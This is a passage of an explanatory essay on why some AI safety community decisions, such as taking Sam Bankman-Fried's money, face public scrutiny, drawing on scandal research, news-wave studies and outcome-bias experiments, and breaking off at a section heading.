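# How scandals, journalists and critics decide which AI safety decisions get examined

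## The AI safety community, its critics and the events of 2022 to 2024

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders, nonprofit organisations and advocates who work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including human extinction. A rough count of staff at its organisations, which leaves out many academics, found about 400 people working in it full time in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. Its members have made consequential choices about whose money to take, which AI companies to help or join, when to appeal to the public and what to ask of governments. Outsiders have examined a few of those choices in great detail. Most of the others have received little attention outside the community's own web forums, and some have received little even there.

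### The community and its money

Much of the AI safety community's money and many of its staff come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good. An AFP explainer from autumn 2026, carried by The Standard of Hong Kong, traces the idea to a 1972 argument by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. Singer argued that if you ought to ruin your clothes to save a drowning child, you ought also to make sacrifices for people dying in distant countries, because distance makes no moral difference. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which analyses how much good charities do. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate at least a tenth of their income.

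Effective altruism first focused on global poverty, then also took up farmed animals and global catastrophic risk. Its interest in catastrophic risk owes a good deal to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. If the future could hold vastly more people than are alive today, even a small reduction in the chance of extinction is worth a great deal, and many longtermists came to think AI was the most likely cause.

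The AI safety community overlaps with EA but is distinct from it. Many effective altruists give to global health charities and take no interest in AI. AI safety also owes much to rationalism, an online community that grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent machines could wipe out humanity. Some people whom outsiders consider effective altruists reject the label. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says he is not part of the movement, although Karnofsky was once his roommate and is now his brother-in-law. Critics and reporters often attribute one group's actions to the other, sometimes fairly and sometimes not.

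The community has also historically worked mostly behind the scenes, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, and protest groups such as PauseAI and Stop AI represent a different approach. Private influence leaves little public record, because outsiders seldom learn of advice to a company or a decision not to publish a result.

Grants are better documented. Before 2022 the largest funder was Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and reported having given more than $4 billion since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). A minority of that went to AI safety, which had received about $336 million by roughly 2023, or 12 percent of the organization's giving to that point. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has also funded grants through the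 Survival and Flourishing Fund since 2019. Some very large single gifts came from cryptocurrency fortunes, including one in 2021 worth about $665 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI.

The FTX Future Fund, an offshoot of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started in February 2022. By August it had committed an estimated $32 million to AI safety projects. In November the exchange failed and the fund closed. The sum was small compared with Open Philanthropy's, but people had made plans expecting far more, perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year for longtermist causes generally.

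After FTX collapsed, the field depended on its older donors. Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023 and Tallinn's fund about $30 million. Money is now much less scarce. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest for people seeking grants, ranks Coefficient Giving as the biggest funder by far and forecasts that it will more than double its 2025 donations. Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, reports that it has directed $266 million towards reducing AI risk since 2018, up from a published total of $89 million at the end of 2025. The only newcomer among the big funders is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The others have funded the field for years, so a small number of people have made its main funding decisions both before and after FTX's collapse.

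### Four events

- November 2022: FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Bankman-Fried had been a vocal champion of effective altruism and one of its largest funders, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud.
- March 2023: On 28 March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. A day later *Time* ran an essay in which Yudkowsky called a pause too weak and argued for a worldwide shutdown of large training runs, enforced if necessary by airstrikes on data centres.
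- November 2023: On 17 November OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within a week, and three of the directors who had opposed him, Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats.
- February to September 2024: Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the most expensive AI models test for and guard against catastrophic misuse. It passed the legislature, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

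These events differ in kind. The FTX case concerned a crime by a donor, and the people who had taken his money were not on trial. The letter and the essay were deliberate public attempts to persuade. OpenAI's board used a legal power and lost the contest that followed. The fight over SB 1047 was an ordinary dispute about a bill, though an unusually bitter one. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reported that Wiener compared it to the gang war in *West Side Story*.

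### Two hostile camps

AI ethics critics are scholars and advocates who hold that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as bias, labour exploitation and concentrated power. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, made this case in Wired's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*. The article appeared on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX went bankrupt. Gebru observed that the press was scrutinising effective altruism over Bankman-Fried's business but had written less about its hold on AI research. She argued that billionaires' money had shifted the field's priorities towards a hypothetical apocalypse and had helped to start a race to build ever larger models, with OpenAI as the leading example.

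The second half of that argument is more interesting because some safety researchers also worry that their own community helped create the companies now racing one another. But the argument covers a rather broad group of people. Gebru ties Elon Musk and Peter Thiel to the movement partly through talks they gave at EA conferences, which is weak evidence that EA's reasoning guided how they used their money.

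Four months later, the same critics objected to the pause letter. On 31 March DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded, published a reply accusing the letter of "fearmongering and AI hype". DAIR said the letter ignored the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. It supported regulation, asking for laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs and make builders answerable for what their systems produce. It also endorsed the letter's line, quoted in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), that decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". DAIR disputed the letter's choice of harms and the right of well-funded academics to speak for the people who suffer them.

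Accelerationists are investors, founders and writers who want AI developed faster and oppose most regulation aimed at catastrophic risk. The name comes from "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, which began on social media in 2022 as a joke at EA's expense. In *The Automation Race*, Roose describes an e/acc party in San Francisco where a banner read "Accelerate or Die" and guests shared a scorn for "doomers" and "decels", the people who want to slow the technology down. The movement's adherents think the benefits of AI far outweigh the harms and would rather see powerful models released openly than held by a few large companies.

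The camp began in nightclubs but has wealthy members. In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen dismissed fears about AI as a "moral panic" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He divided those who spread it into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the danger, and "Bootleggers", who exploit the alarm for gain. By 2026, Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had founded Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates friendly to AI and campaigns against advocates of regulation, according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026). The same guide separates e/acc from a more nationalist "tech right", whose chief worry is that regulation would let China win. The two groups agree on most questions about safety rules.

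The ethics critics and the accelerationists oppose each other. In October 2023 Andreessen published a manifesto with what Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) called an enemies list, which includes "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" alongside "existential risk". In Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Émile Torres, a philosopher who works with Gebru, describes an imaginary map of ideologies five feet across. Torres places AI ethics three feet from accelerationism and EA, which are about an inch apart because both dream of a vast technological future and differ mainly over the risk of getting there.

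The ethics critics and the safety community seem much closer on near-term policy. Both want binding rules for AI companies, while the accelerationists want few or none. The ethics critics also think that the industry exaggerates what its systems can do, whereas accelerationists and safety researchers agree that the technology is enormously powerful but disagree about whether that is good.

Two camps with little in common have used the same scandal. Gebru used Bankman-Fried in 2022 to argue that EA money was speeding up a harmful technology. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, used him to argue nearly the reverse in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'* reports that Sankar called effective altruism the force behind the warnings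 and cited Bankman-Fried's talk of protecting humanity as an example of how such language can hide self-interest. The fraud is a fair reason to ask how carefully the movement chose its donors, but it has no bearing on whether Coxon was right about AI.

### Decisions and their examination

In this history, a decision is a choice that an identifiable person or organisation made when other options were open, such as accepting a donation, signing a letter, voting out a chief executive or sponsoring a bill. Choosing to do nothing also counts. An examination is a sustained attempt, in public or inside the community, to establish what the deciders chose, why they chose it, and whether it was a mistake. A hostile headline or a week of angry posts is not an examination, though either may lead to one. A postmortem is a written account of what went wrong and why, by those involved or someone they appoint.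 A self-history is a broader term for any account of the community's past by its own members.

Journalists and critics usually examine a decision only when an event makes it newsworthy, which can be long after it was made. People had accepted Bankman-Fried's money months or years before the bankruptcy, and Altman's dismissal prompted reporters and critics to look back at the safety community's early support for OpenAI. The pause letter was examined almost immediately because its publication was itself the news. If prominent outlets and opponents then together treat someone's conduct as serious wrongdoing, the result is a media scandal. The scandal is separate from the conduct. Bankman-Fried was stealing from his customers before any newspaper knew of it, and people who have done nothing wrong can also become the subject of a scandal.

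People who judge an old decision after a disaster risk outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how it turned out and not by what could have been known when it was made. Suppose a doctor goes ahead with a heart operation that relieves pain and adds years of life, but kills 8 patients in every 100. Whether this patient survives doesn't change how good the decision was, yet people tend to think worse of the doctor if the patient dies. The example comes from Baron and Hershey's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988). *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated their experiment with 692 participants.

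Baron and Hershey accept that an outsider who cannot tell what the decider knew may reasonably take a bad result as a first sign of bad thinking. Outsiders looking at a private grant are often in that position. A bad result can therefore justify opening an inquiry, but it does not settle what the inquiry should find. Baron and Hershey also remark in passing that nobody usually sets up a commission of inquiry into policies that turn out well. If so, outcomes affect which decisions are examined, and a reckless choice that happened to cause no trouble may never be.

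Publicity and opponents with a reason to look also affect which decisions get examined, not just bad outcomes. Nobody had lost money or been hurt when critics took up the pause letter, and SB 1047 drew its fiercest attacks before it had any effect. *Effective obfuscation*, White's critique of both EA and e/acc, notes that people outside Silicon Valley first began to hear of effective altruism as Bankman-Fried, one of its donors, rose and fell.

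People inside the community give a noticeably different list when asked about its mistakes. *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made* summarizes interviews with 17 AI safety experts. Both the summary and its readers' discussion focus on long-running habits. Nine of the experts thought the field had relied too heavily on abstract theoretical arguments. Three said it was too close to the leading AI companies, and three said it had underrated public opinion and policy as routes to safety. Taking FTX's money was not among the main themes, perhaps because the experts saw that as EA's failure and not their own field's. Few of the habits they named are tied to a particular date, wrongdoer or news event.

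The community made many choices about funding, research, hiring and politics, and some of those its members regret most never led to a public scandal like the one in November 2022. Why did outsiders examine the choices behind these four events rather than others?

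## How a past decision becomes a scandal

Political scientists have asked much the same question about presidents, governors and ministers, who have had enough scandals to count. Media researchers have measured how quickly news stories grow and fade, and psychologists have tested how people judge a decision once they know how it turned out. None of this work concerns AI safety, but it gives a fairly clear account of how an old decision comes to attract attention, which depends only partly on how good the decision was.

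### Press and opponents

In *Scandal Potential*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan (2015) argued that the exposure of wrongdoing only partly explains why scandals happen, since some thin allegations get far more coverage than some well-documented wrongdoing. He therefore asked why presidents suffer media scandals at some times and not others.

Nyhan argues that the press and the opposition party produce a scandal together. Reporters who accuse a president themselves risk looking biased, so they prefer to quote opponents who make the accusation. Opponents need newspapers to report what they say. When both take up an allegation, news stories prompt new statements from opponents, which lead to more stories. If either stays out, the allegation tends to fade. He says the Bush administration's ties to Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, never became a lasting scandal because the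 opposition did not keep campaigning on them.

To test this, Nyhan searched the front pages of the *Washington Post* from 1977 to 2008 for stories that called a controversy about the president or the executive branch a scandal, either in the headline or in the reporter's own voice. Counting only the first such story for each controversy, he found 28 scandals in 1,670 weeks, or about one every 60 weeks. This measure is less arbitrary than it sounds, because the *Post* ran almost 200 reports on Whitewater, a dispute over the Clintons' property investments, before it began to use the word "scandal" in 1994.

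Scandals were more likely when the other party's supporters disliked the president. Nyhan gives the example of the leak of CIA officer Valerie Plame's name. In September 2003, 16% of Democrats approved of George W. Bush, and Nyhan's statistical model gave a 52% chance of a new scandal in one week of early October. If 80% of Democrats had approved, as they did soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the estimated chance would have been 11%. The direction of the effect is more reliable than the percentages, because real scandals were far rarer than one week in two and Nyhan had to set aside differences between presidents to calculate the percentages.

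Crowded news made scandals less likely. A simple comparison can't show this, because a scandal itself makes the news busy, and a president in trouble may create other news to distract from it. In such a comparison, busy weeks had slightly more scandals. Nyhan therefore used events that no politician could arrange, such as hurricanes, earthquakes, plane crashes, mass shootings and celebrity deaths, as what statisticians call an instrument. If scandals become rarer in the weeks when these events occur, and the events affect scandals only by taking up news time, then the crowding must be the cause.

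None of the 28 scandals began in such a week. For a slow week in March 1992, when the *Post* first called the dispute over bank loans to Iraq a scandal, the model's estimated chance of a scandal beginning is 10.5%. A story as big as Princess Diana's death would have cut that to 3.6%. Other news also displaces coverage of a scandal already under way. At the height of the 2007 controversy over the dismissal of US attorneys, a major unrelated news event would have reduced the predicted number of front-page scandal stories that week from 0.67 to almost zero.

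Nyhan's *Media Scandals Are Political Events* repeated the analysis with state governors, because five presidents are a small sample. It found 45 scandals in 23 states, using Associated Press reports from all 50 states between 1977 and 2010. A fall in a governor's approval from 69% to 40% roughly doubled the predicted chance of a scandal in the following year, from 15% to 32%. Both predictions are again far above the actual rate of about 2.5% a year. The effect of approval on whether a scandal began was statistically significant in only two of three models, though its effect on the amount of scandal coverage was significant in all three.

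He used natural disasters in a neighbouring state whose media market crossed the border as a measure of crowded news. Such a disaster lowered the chance of a scandal by two percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.7), which is most of the 2.5% base rate.

Nyhan also expected more scandals where the opposition controlled the state legislature or the attorney general's office, since both can investigate a governor. He compared places where the opposition had narrowly won control with places where it had narrowly lost, because little else should differ between them. He found no consistent effect. Among presidents, an opposition Congress made a difference in one statistical model but not in the others. This is only weak evidence of no effect, because the close-election estimates are imprecise. Even an ordinary regression on the governors is consistent with a rise of about one percentage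 point, which would be large compared with 2.5%. Still, opponents may not need formal power to start a scandal if they have willing reporters and a receptive audience.

Neither study shows that evidence is unimportant. Nyhan could not observe how much misconduct there was, and he accepts that strong enough evidence will cause a scandal in any week. The evidence of fraud at FTX was surely that strong. Context matters most in the many cases where people can reasonably disagree about whether anyone did wrong, which include most of the AI safety community's disputed choices.

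### News waves

Once a story breaks, coverage can lead to more coverage. The media scholar Peter Vasterman (2018), in *From Media Hype to Twitter Storm*, defines a media hype as "a media-generated, wall-to-wall news wave, triggered by one specific event", which newsroom routines then enlarge. A striking event sets a theme, and editors start to publish smaller stories on that theme that they would have ignored a week earlier. Officials and campaigners react, their reactions become news, and the extra coverage makes the theme look even more newsworthy.

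Vasterman took the idea partly from Mark Fishman's 1978 study of crime waves. In the case Fishman studied, a television reporter grouped three minor stories under the heading of crimes against the elderly. Other reporters looked for more such cases, and politicians demanded action. The number of stories about a crime can rise sharply in this way while the number of crimes stays level or falls.

An old decision can enter the news the same way, even when no new fact about it has emerged. Gebru's *Wired* article appeared soon after the bankruptcy but did not depend on anything in FTX's financial records. Its timing fits Vasterman's account, though one article is little evidence about newsrooms in general.

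Vasterman warns that it is hard to establish whether such coverage is excessive. Researchers can compare the number of stories about earthquakes with the number of earthquakes, but they can't do the same for random violence or sexual abuse, because publicity changes how people define the problem and how willing they are to report it. The same difficulty arises with a movement's mistakes. After a scandal, former members may come forward with complaints they had kept to themselves, and a reader cannot easily tell whether there was more wrongdoing than before or only more people willing to talk.

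Van Atteveldt, Ruigrok and colleagues (2018), in *News waves in a changing media landscape 1950-2014*, measured news waves without judging whether the coverage was excessive. They ran almost four million articles from the Dutch newspaper *De Telegraaf* through software that groups words that tend to appear together, then looked for topics that suddenly drew far more attention than their average for the year. A long wave had to last at least seven days and rise at least four standard deviations above the average on one of those days. An intense wave had to rise at least six standard deviations above it.

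Waves of coverage contained 4.5% of all articles from 1950 to 1970, 3.1% from 1971 to 1994 and 4.3% from 1999 to 2014. The share did not rise steadily, as the researchers had expected it to under commercial pressure. The average wave lasted about eight days. Between 20% and 35% of its articles appeared on a single day and less than 10% the day after, and coverage had almost stopped within about a week.

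These figures come from one newspaper, so they cannot show how much outlets copy one another, an important part of the theory. The software also counted Christmas as a wave, and it missed a real wave about the politician Geert Wilders because the words involved were too common. A long affair with several peaks may appear in the data as several short ones. Even so, a week of heavy coverage is not long enough to establish what somebody decided years earlier and why. An examination requires something that keeps attention on the subject, such as a trial, a hearing or persistent opponents.

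### Who orders an inquiry

Governments can also keep attention on a subject by appointing a public inquiry. In Britain, ministers usually decide whether to hold one. The Inquiries Act 2005 allows a minister to set up an inquiry where events have caused public concern but does not require one, and the minister who decides may be the person an inquiry would damage most.

In *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame* (2010), Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan studied how politicians decide whether to hold an inquiry. He used British broadsheets from 1984 to 2003 to find issues that led to an inquiry, and compared them with a random sample of the 620 he found that did not. Without that comparison, he could not have told what set the first group apart. Short-term blame avoidance, the amount of press coverage and the government's popularity all strongly influenced the decision. None of these factors measures how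 much there was to learn, though heavy coverage presumably reflects an event's seriousness to some degree. A later review chapter, *Blame Avoidance and Crisis Inquiries*, likewise concludes that how people assign blame helps predict whether an inquiry follows.

Ministers keep a good deal of influence after they agree to an inquiry. Scholars and parliamentarians have complained for at least a century that ministers appoint the chair, set the terms of reference and control the resources (Flinders, 2024, *The New Politics of Public Inquiries*). *Scything the grass* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2007) followed the coverage of 40 British events and found that it faded no faster after the government appointed an inquiry than it did for events without one. This does not support critics' frequent claim that ministers use inquiries to make the public forget a scandal.

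### Judging by results

People who examine a past decision have to judge whether it was a mistake when they already know how it turned out. Baron and Hershey measured how much that knowledge distorts the judgment. In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). On average, they gave a doctor who went ahead with a heart operation 0.85 if the patient lived and −0.05 if the patient died, although they knew the odds, which were the same in both cases.

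Each student had read both versions, and many remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which probably shrank the gap. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, each participant saw only one version. Participants gave the doctor's decision an average rating of 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient made the decision himself, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90.

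People who reject judging decisions by their outcomes still do it. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students whether the outcome ought to count, and the seven who said no showed the bias anyway. In the replication, the 44 participants who thought outcomes should not count gave an average rating of 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure. Perhaps more worryingly, most participants thought outcomes should count.

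Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with money and a fair roulette wheel, so that participants could not assume the decision-maker had missed something, as they might have with the unlucky doctor. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, they rated his decision at 15.1 if the gamble would have failed and 9.3 if it would have paid off.

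The problem is worse in real cases, because people rarely know what the odds were. Baron and Hershey point to earlier work on hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an event was more predictable than it was. Someone looking back at a donor's collapse is likely to overestimate how visible the warning signs were, and also to judge the people who took the money more harshly simply because things went badly. As a remedy, Baron and Hershey suggest reviewing the decision from the point of view of the person who made it, at the time they made it.

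### A simple model

These findings fit into a rough formula:

*Chance of examination = (chance of a visible bad outcome × chance that it is publicised × chance that those responsible answer) + chance of routine review*

Publicity here means that a bad outcome, once visible, reaches a wide audience. Those responsible answer when they open the records, give a full explanation or appoint someone to investigate. Routine review covers audits and evaluations that happen regardless of the outcome. To avoid double counting, it includes only decisions that the scandal route misses. Nyhan's and Vasterman's work bears mainly on publicity, and Sulitzeanu-Kenan's on whether those responsible answer.

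The chances in the bracket multiply, so one low chance is enough to make an examination by this route unlikely. If half of all visible bad outcomes become public, and those responsible answer in half of those cases, only a quarter of them lead to an examination.

The formula fits FTX and OpenAI's board crisis better than it fits the pause letter or SB 1047, which critics attacked before any harm had occurred. For cases like the pause letter and SB 1047, "visible bad outcome" should be changed to "visible trigger".

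Some invented numbers illustrate the kind of record this process leaves. Suppose a community makes 100 decisions, 20 poorly reasoned and 80 sound. Visible bad outcomes follow 30% of the poor decisions and 10% of the sound ones.

| Illustration | Visible bad outcome | No visible bad outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly reasoned | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Sound | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 14 | 86 | 100 |

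Without routine review, only 14 decisions are candidates for examination, of which 8 were sound and 6 were poor. Nobody looks at the other 14 poor decisions. Publicity and silence then reduce the number of candidates. At the one-in-four rate above, the community would examine three or four decisions, about two of them sound.

Suppose, more generously, that examiners look at all 14 candidates. Fair-minded examiners would condemn 6 and clear 8, so the record would be wrong only about the 14 poor decisions that never came up. Examiners who judged purely by results would also condemn the 8 sound decisions, and the record would be wrong about 22 decisions out of 100. Someone who assumed that every decision had been sound would be wrong about only 20.

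That is an extreme case, since participants in the experiments rated unlucky decisions lower but did not condemn them all. If examiners wrongly condemned half of the unlucky but sound decisions, the record would contain 18 errors. People would still learn to avoid some reasonable risks, and the habits behind the 14 lucky mistakes would continue.

The finding that most candidates were sound depends on the invented share of decisions that were poor. If more than a quarter of all decisions were poor, most of the candidates would be poor too, and scandals would look like a better guide. Nobody knows the true share for the AI safety community. The proportion of poor decisions that escape is 70% however many poor decisions there are, because it depends only on how often a poor decision leads to visible trouble.

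Choosing which decisions to review by their bad outcomes also has some merit. In the illustration, 6 of the 14 decisions with visible bad outcomes were poor (43%), compared with 14 of the other 86 (16%). An organisation with time for only a few reviews will therefore find more mistakes by starting where things went wrong. If it also reviewed a quarter of the decisions without visible bad outcomes, it would carry out about 21 more reviews to find three or four more mistakes. The extra work helps to explain why routine review is easy to put off, even though those mistakes would not have come to light through a scandal.

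Uneven publicity adds a further distortion. Suppose a bad outcome has a 60% chance of wide publicity if the person responsible is famous and disliked, and a 20% chance if they are obscure or popular. A sound decision by the disliked person, with a 10% chance of a bad outcome, then has a 6% chance of becoming a public controversy. So does a poor decision by the popular person, with a 30% chance of a bad outcome. The threefold difference in publicity cancels out the difference in quality. In Nyhan's model, a single large news event in 1992 reduced the chance of a scandal in a given week by about the same factor, although Nyhan was not estimating the chance that a particular decision becomes a scandal.

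### From politicians to researchers and donors

Other major news probably crowds out AI safety scandals much as it does political ones, because newsrooms have limited space. A hurricane can push a story about a grantmaker off the front page as easily as one about a governor. The effect should be weaker in specialist technology publications, whose reporters keep covering AI during a storm, and weaker still on the AI safety community's own forums.

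The idea that the press and political opponents create scandals together also seems to fit AI safety. AI ethics critics and accelerationists supply reporters with allegations and quotations, much as an opposition party does. But while a party always has voters to please and a reason to attack the president, the AI safety community's critics become active or lose interest depending on the subject. There is also no regular approval rating for effective altruism or AI safety, so there is no clear equivalent to a governor's approval falling from 69% to 40%.

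Nyhan expects his theory of presidential scandals to apply well to governors and less well to individual legislators, because there is less public demand for scandal about little-known people. Most decision-makers in the AI safety community are more obscure than a state legislator, but Sam Altman and Sam Bankman-Fried are better known than most governors. If Nyhan is right, decisions involving a famous person should attract far more scrutiny than equally important ones made by a foundation programme officer.

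The findings on inquiries are the hardest to apply outside government, because a private donor who refuses an inquiry does not have to face parliament and eventually the voters, as a minister does. Hinterleitner (2022), writing about political fights over blame, argues that governments have little incentive to address a controversial issue when institutions spread the blame widely. A loose community also spreads blame widely, since funders and grantees can blame each other and both can say that the movement has no leader. Full answers are therefore likely to be rare except where a court can compel them. But people who value admitting mistakes might answer when a minister would not, and the research on governments does not show how often that happens.

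Visible bad outcomes are also likely to be rarer in AI safety than in politics. An accusation against a governor usually concerns a particular payment, appointment or affair. Many of the AI safety community's choices were bets about how a technology would develop over decades, and a mistaken bet may never lead to an event that makes the mistake obvious to everyone. People still disagree, for example, about whether early support for OpenAI did harm.

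Outcome bias is a finding about people in general, and there is little reason to think that the community's members or its critics are exempt. Baron and Hershey ran their last experiment on 111 students in Baron's own course on thinking and decision-making. The students read about a classmate who drew cards for both of them from two decks, one with equal numbers of red and black cards and one with unknown proportions. A red card won money. In one version the classmate tried the unknown deck, won, and then switched to the ordinary one. In another the classmate lost with the unknown deck before switching. Switching made more sense after a loss, because a black card is evidence against the unknown deck. But when the classmate had won, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and 1 became less willing. When the classmate had lost, 3 of 29 became more willing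 and 12 less willing.

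## How the FTX collapse brought funding and vetting decisions under scrutiny

The scrutiny of the AI safety community's funding began in the cryptocurrency trade press. On 2 November 2022, CoinDesk's *Divisions in Sam Bankman-Fried's Crypto Empire Blur* (2022) described a private balance sheet from Alameda Research, the trading firm that Bankman-Fried had started before FTX. Alameda had $14.6 billion of assets at the end of June, much of it in FTT, a token that FTX itself issued. FTX went bankrupt nine days after the story ran. CoinDesk (2023) later called the balance sheet one of the most consequential documents in financial history, though it was judging the importance of its own scoop.

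According to *Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX*, an MIT teaching case (Shroff and Reavis, 2024), the FTT token made up 40% of Alameda's assets, and Alameda and FTX together held about 90% of all the tokens. The case explains that they could not have sold many without driving down the price, so the assets were worth much less than the balance sheet implied. The price also depended on confidence in FTX, so any doubt about the company reduced the value of the assets that were supposed to support it.

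On 6 November Changpeng Zhao, head of the rival exchange Binance, announced that he would sell his FTT, then worth $580 million. The token's price fell by 80% over the next two days. Customers withdrew more than $6 billion in the 72 hours before FTX halted withdrawals on 8 November, the day of the US midterm elections. Zhao said that day that he might buy the company, but backed out within 24 hours. FTX was about $8 billion short. The Bahamian regulator froze its assets on 10 November, and it filed for bankruptcy on the 11th. The elections competed with the collapse for news coverage, but as Nyhan allowed, strong enough evidence will cause a scandal even when there is a lot of other news.

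The staff of the FTX Future Fund resigned on 10 November (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). Nick Beckstead, a philosopher, ran the fund. In an open letter, he, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses behind the fund, and that it would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed to. William MacAskill, the co-founder of Giving What We Can and an unpaid adviser to the fund, also signed.

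Readers of the letter on the Effective Altruism Forum soon began asking about events at Alameda in 2018. One pointed to claims on Twitter that Bankman-Fried had behaved unethically there and that the movement had covered it up. Former Alameda employees joined the thread and argued over what had happened.

Press scrutiny followed within about a week. By 18 November, Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018* (2022) had reported that trustees of the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's main institution, considered allegations about Bankman-Fried's business practices in 2018 and took no action. Semafor, in which Bankman-Fried was an investor, asked whether he had used the movement's ideas to justify financial wrongdoing or merely to hide it, and what part the institutions he funded had played. Many other journalists asked similar questions. For *Is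 Effective Altruism Now Defective?*, Van Zuylen-Wood (2022) met a New York organiser who was wondering about her movement's role in the collapse. McBain (2023), in *The philosopher and the crypto king*, asked whether Bankman-Fried had gambled with other people's money to do the most good.

Between them, the press and the forum re-examined five earlier decisions: how leaders handled the 2018 dispute at Alameda, praising Bankman-Fried in public, taking his money, relying so heavily on one donor, and giving the money away fast.

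### The 2018 dispute and TIME's investigation

Bankman-Fried founded Alameda in late 2017 with Tara Mac Aulay, who had been chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism. They hired mostly effective altruists and planned to donate half the profits. Jaan Tallinn, the AI safety donor, lent the firm cryptocurrency worth $110 million.

By early 2018 Alameda was losing money on trades and had lost track of more than $4 million of the cryptocurrency XRP. According to Shroff and Reavis, Bankman-Fried put the chance of finding it at 80% and told his managers to count 80% of it as still theirs. In April four executives asked him to resign and offered to buy him out. He refused, and they left along with about half of the 30 employees.

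The missing XRP then turned up. Alameda went back to making millions of dollars a month, and by early 2022 investors valued FTX at $32 billion. Anyone who had taken Bankman-Fried's side in 2018 could easily have concluded that he had been right. Because of outcome bias, people can think well of a donor for years while he succeeds, then blame those who trusted him once he fails.

In March 2023 TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* reported that Mac Aulay and others had warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky, later co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, about Bankman-Fried. It reported that at least three people had warned MacAskill personally in 2018 and 2019. Those who gave the warnings called Bankman-Fried untrustworthy, said he had refused to adopt ordinary business controls, and raised concerns about his relationships with subordinates.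 The article drew on documents from the time and interviews with seven people, several of them anonymous.

The best evidence in the article is a planning document that the executives wrote for the April confrontation. In it they accuse Bankman-Fried of "gross negligence" and of misreporting numbers, and write that he "will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". The document dates from 2018, so hindsight can't have coloured it, as it may have coloured interviews given after the bankruptcy. However, it shows only what the executives believed, not what they told MacAskill. TIME's account of what he was told relied on people's memories and on emails between senior effective altruists, one of whom wrote that MacAskill had dismissed the concerns as "rumor". Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer, recalled that MacAskill "basically threatened" Mac Aulay, but Bouscal did not take part in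 the conversation and heard about it from Mac Aulay straight after a phone call.

Of the people accused, MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer detailed questions because an independent investigation was under way, and Karnofsky did not respond, so readers got one side of several private conversations. The article acknowledged that none of the people who gave warnings had mentioned specific crimes or foreseen the fraud, and that prosecutors dated its start to 2019, after the walkout.

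A former employee who quit Alameda in early 2018 responded to TIME in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*. The employee thought Bankman-Fried was a bad chief executive who never prepared for their meetings and played video games instead of talking, but doubted that he was as vindictive as TIME's sources suggested. Bankman-Fried had let the employee warn job candidates not to join, and the severance agreement did not forbid criticism. Alameda also paid the employee cash for a share of the company that the two sides had agreed on only informally, which was fairer than many start-ups would have been.

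More importantly, the former employee conceded that Alameda's accounts were a mess in 2018, and that the author could plausibly have predicted bad accounts at a larger company run by the same man.

According to The New Yorker, a much later warning came in July 2022, when someone told a private Slack group of effective altruist leaders that the government was investigating Bankman-Fried for a crime. MacAskill told the magazine that he didn't recall seeing the message. If the report is right, this warning matters more than anything said in 2018, because it concerned a possible crime and came while the Future Fund was still making grants.

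### Praise, money and speed

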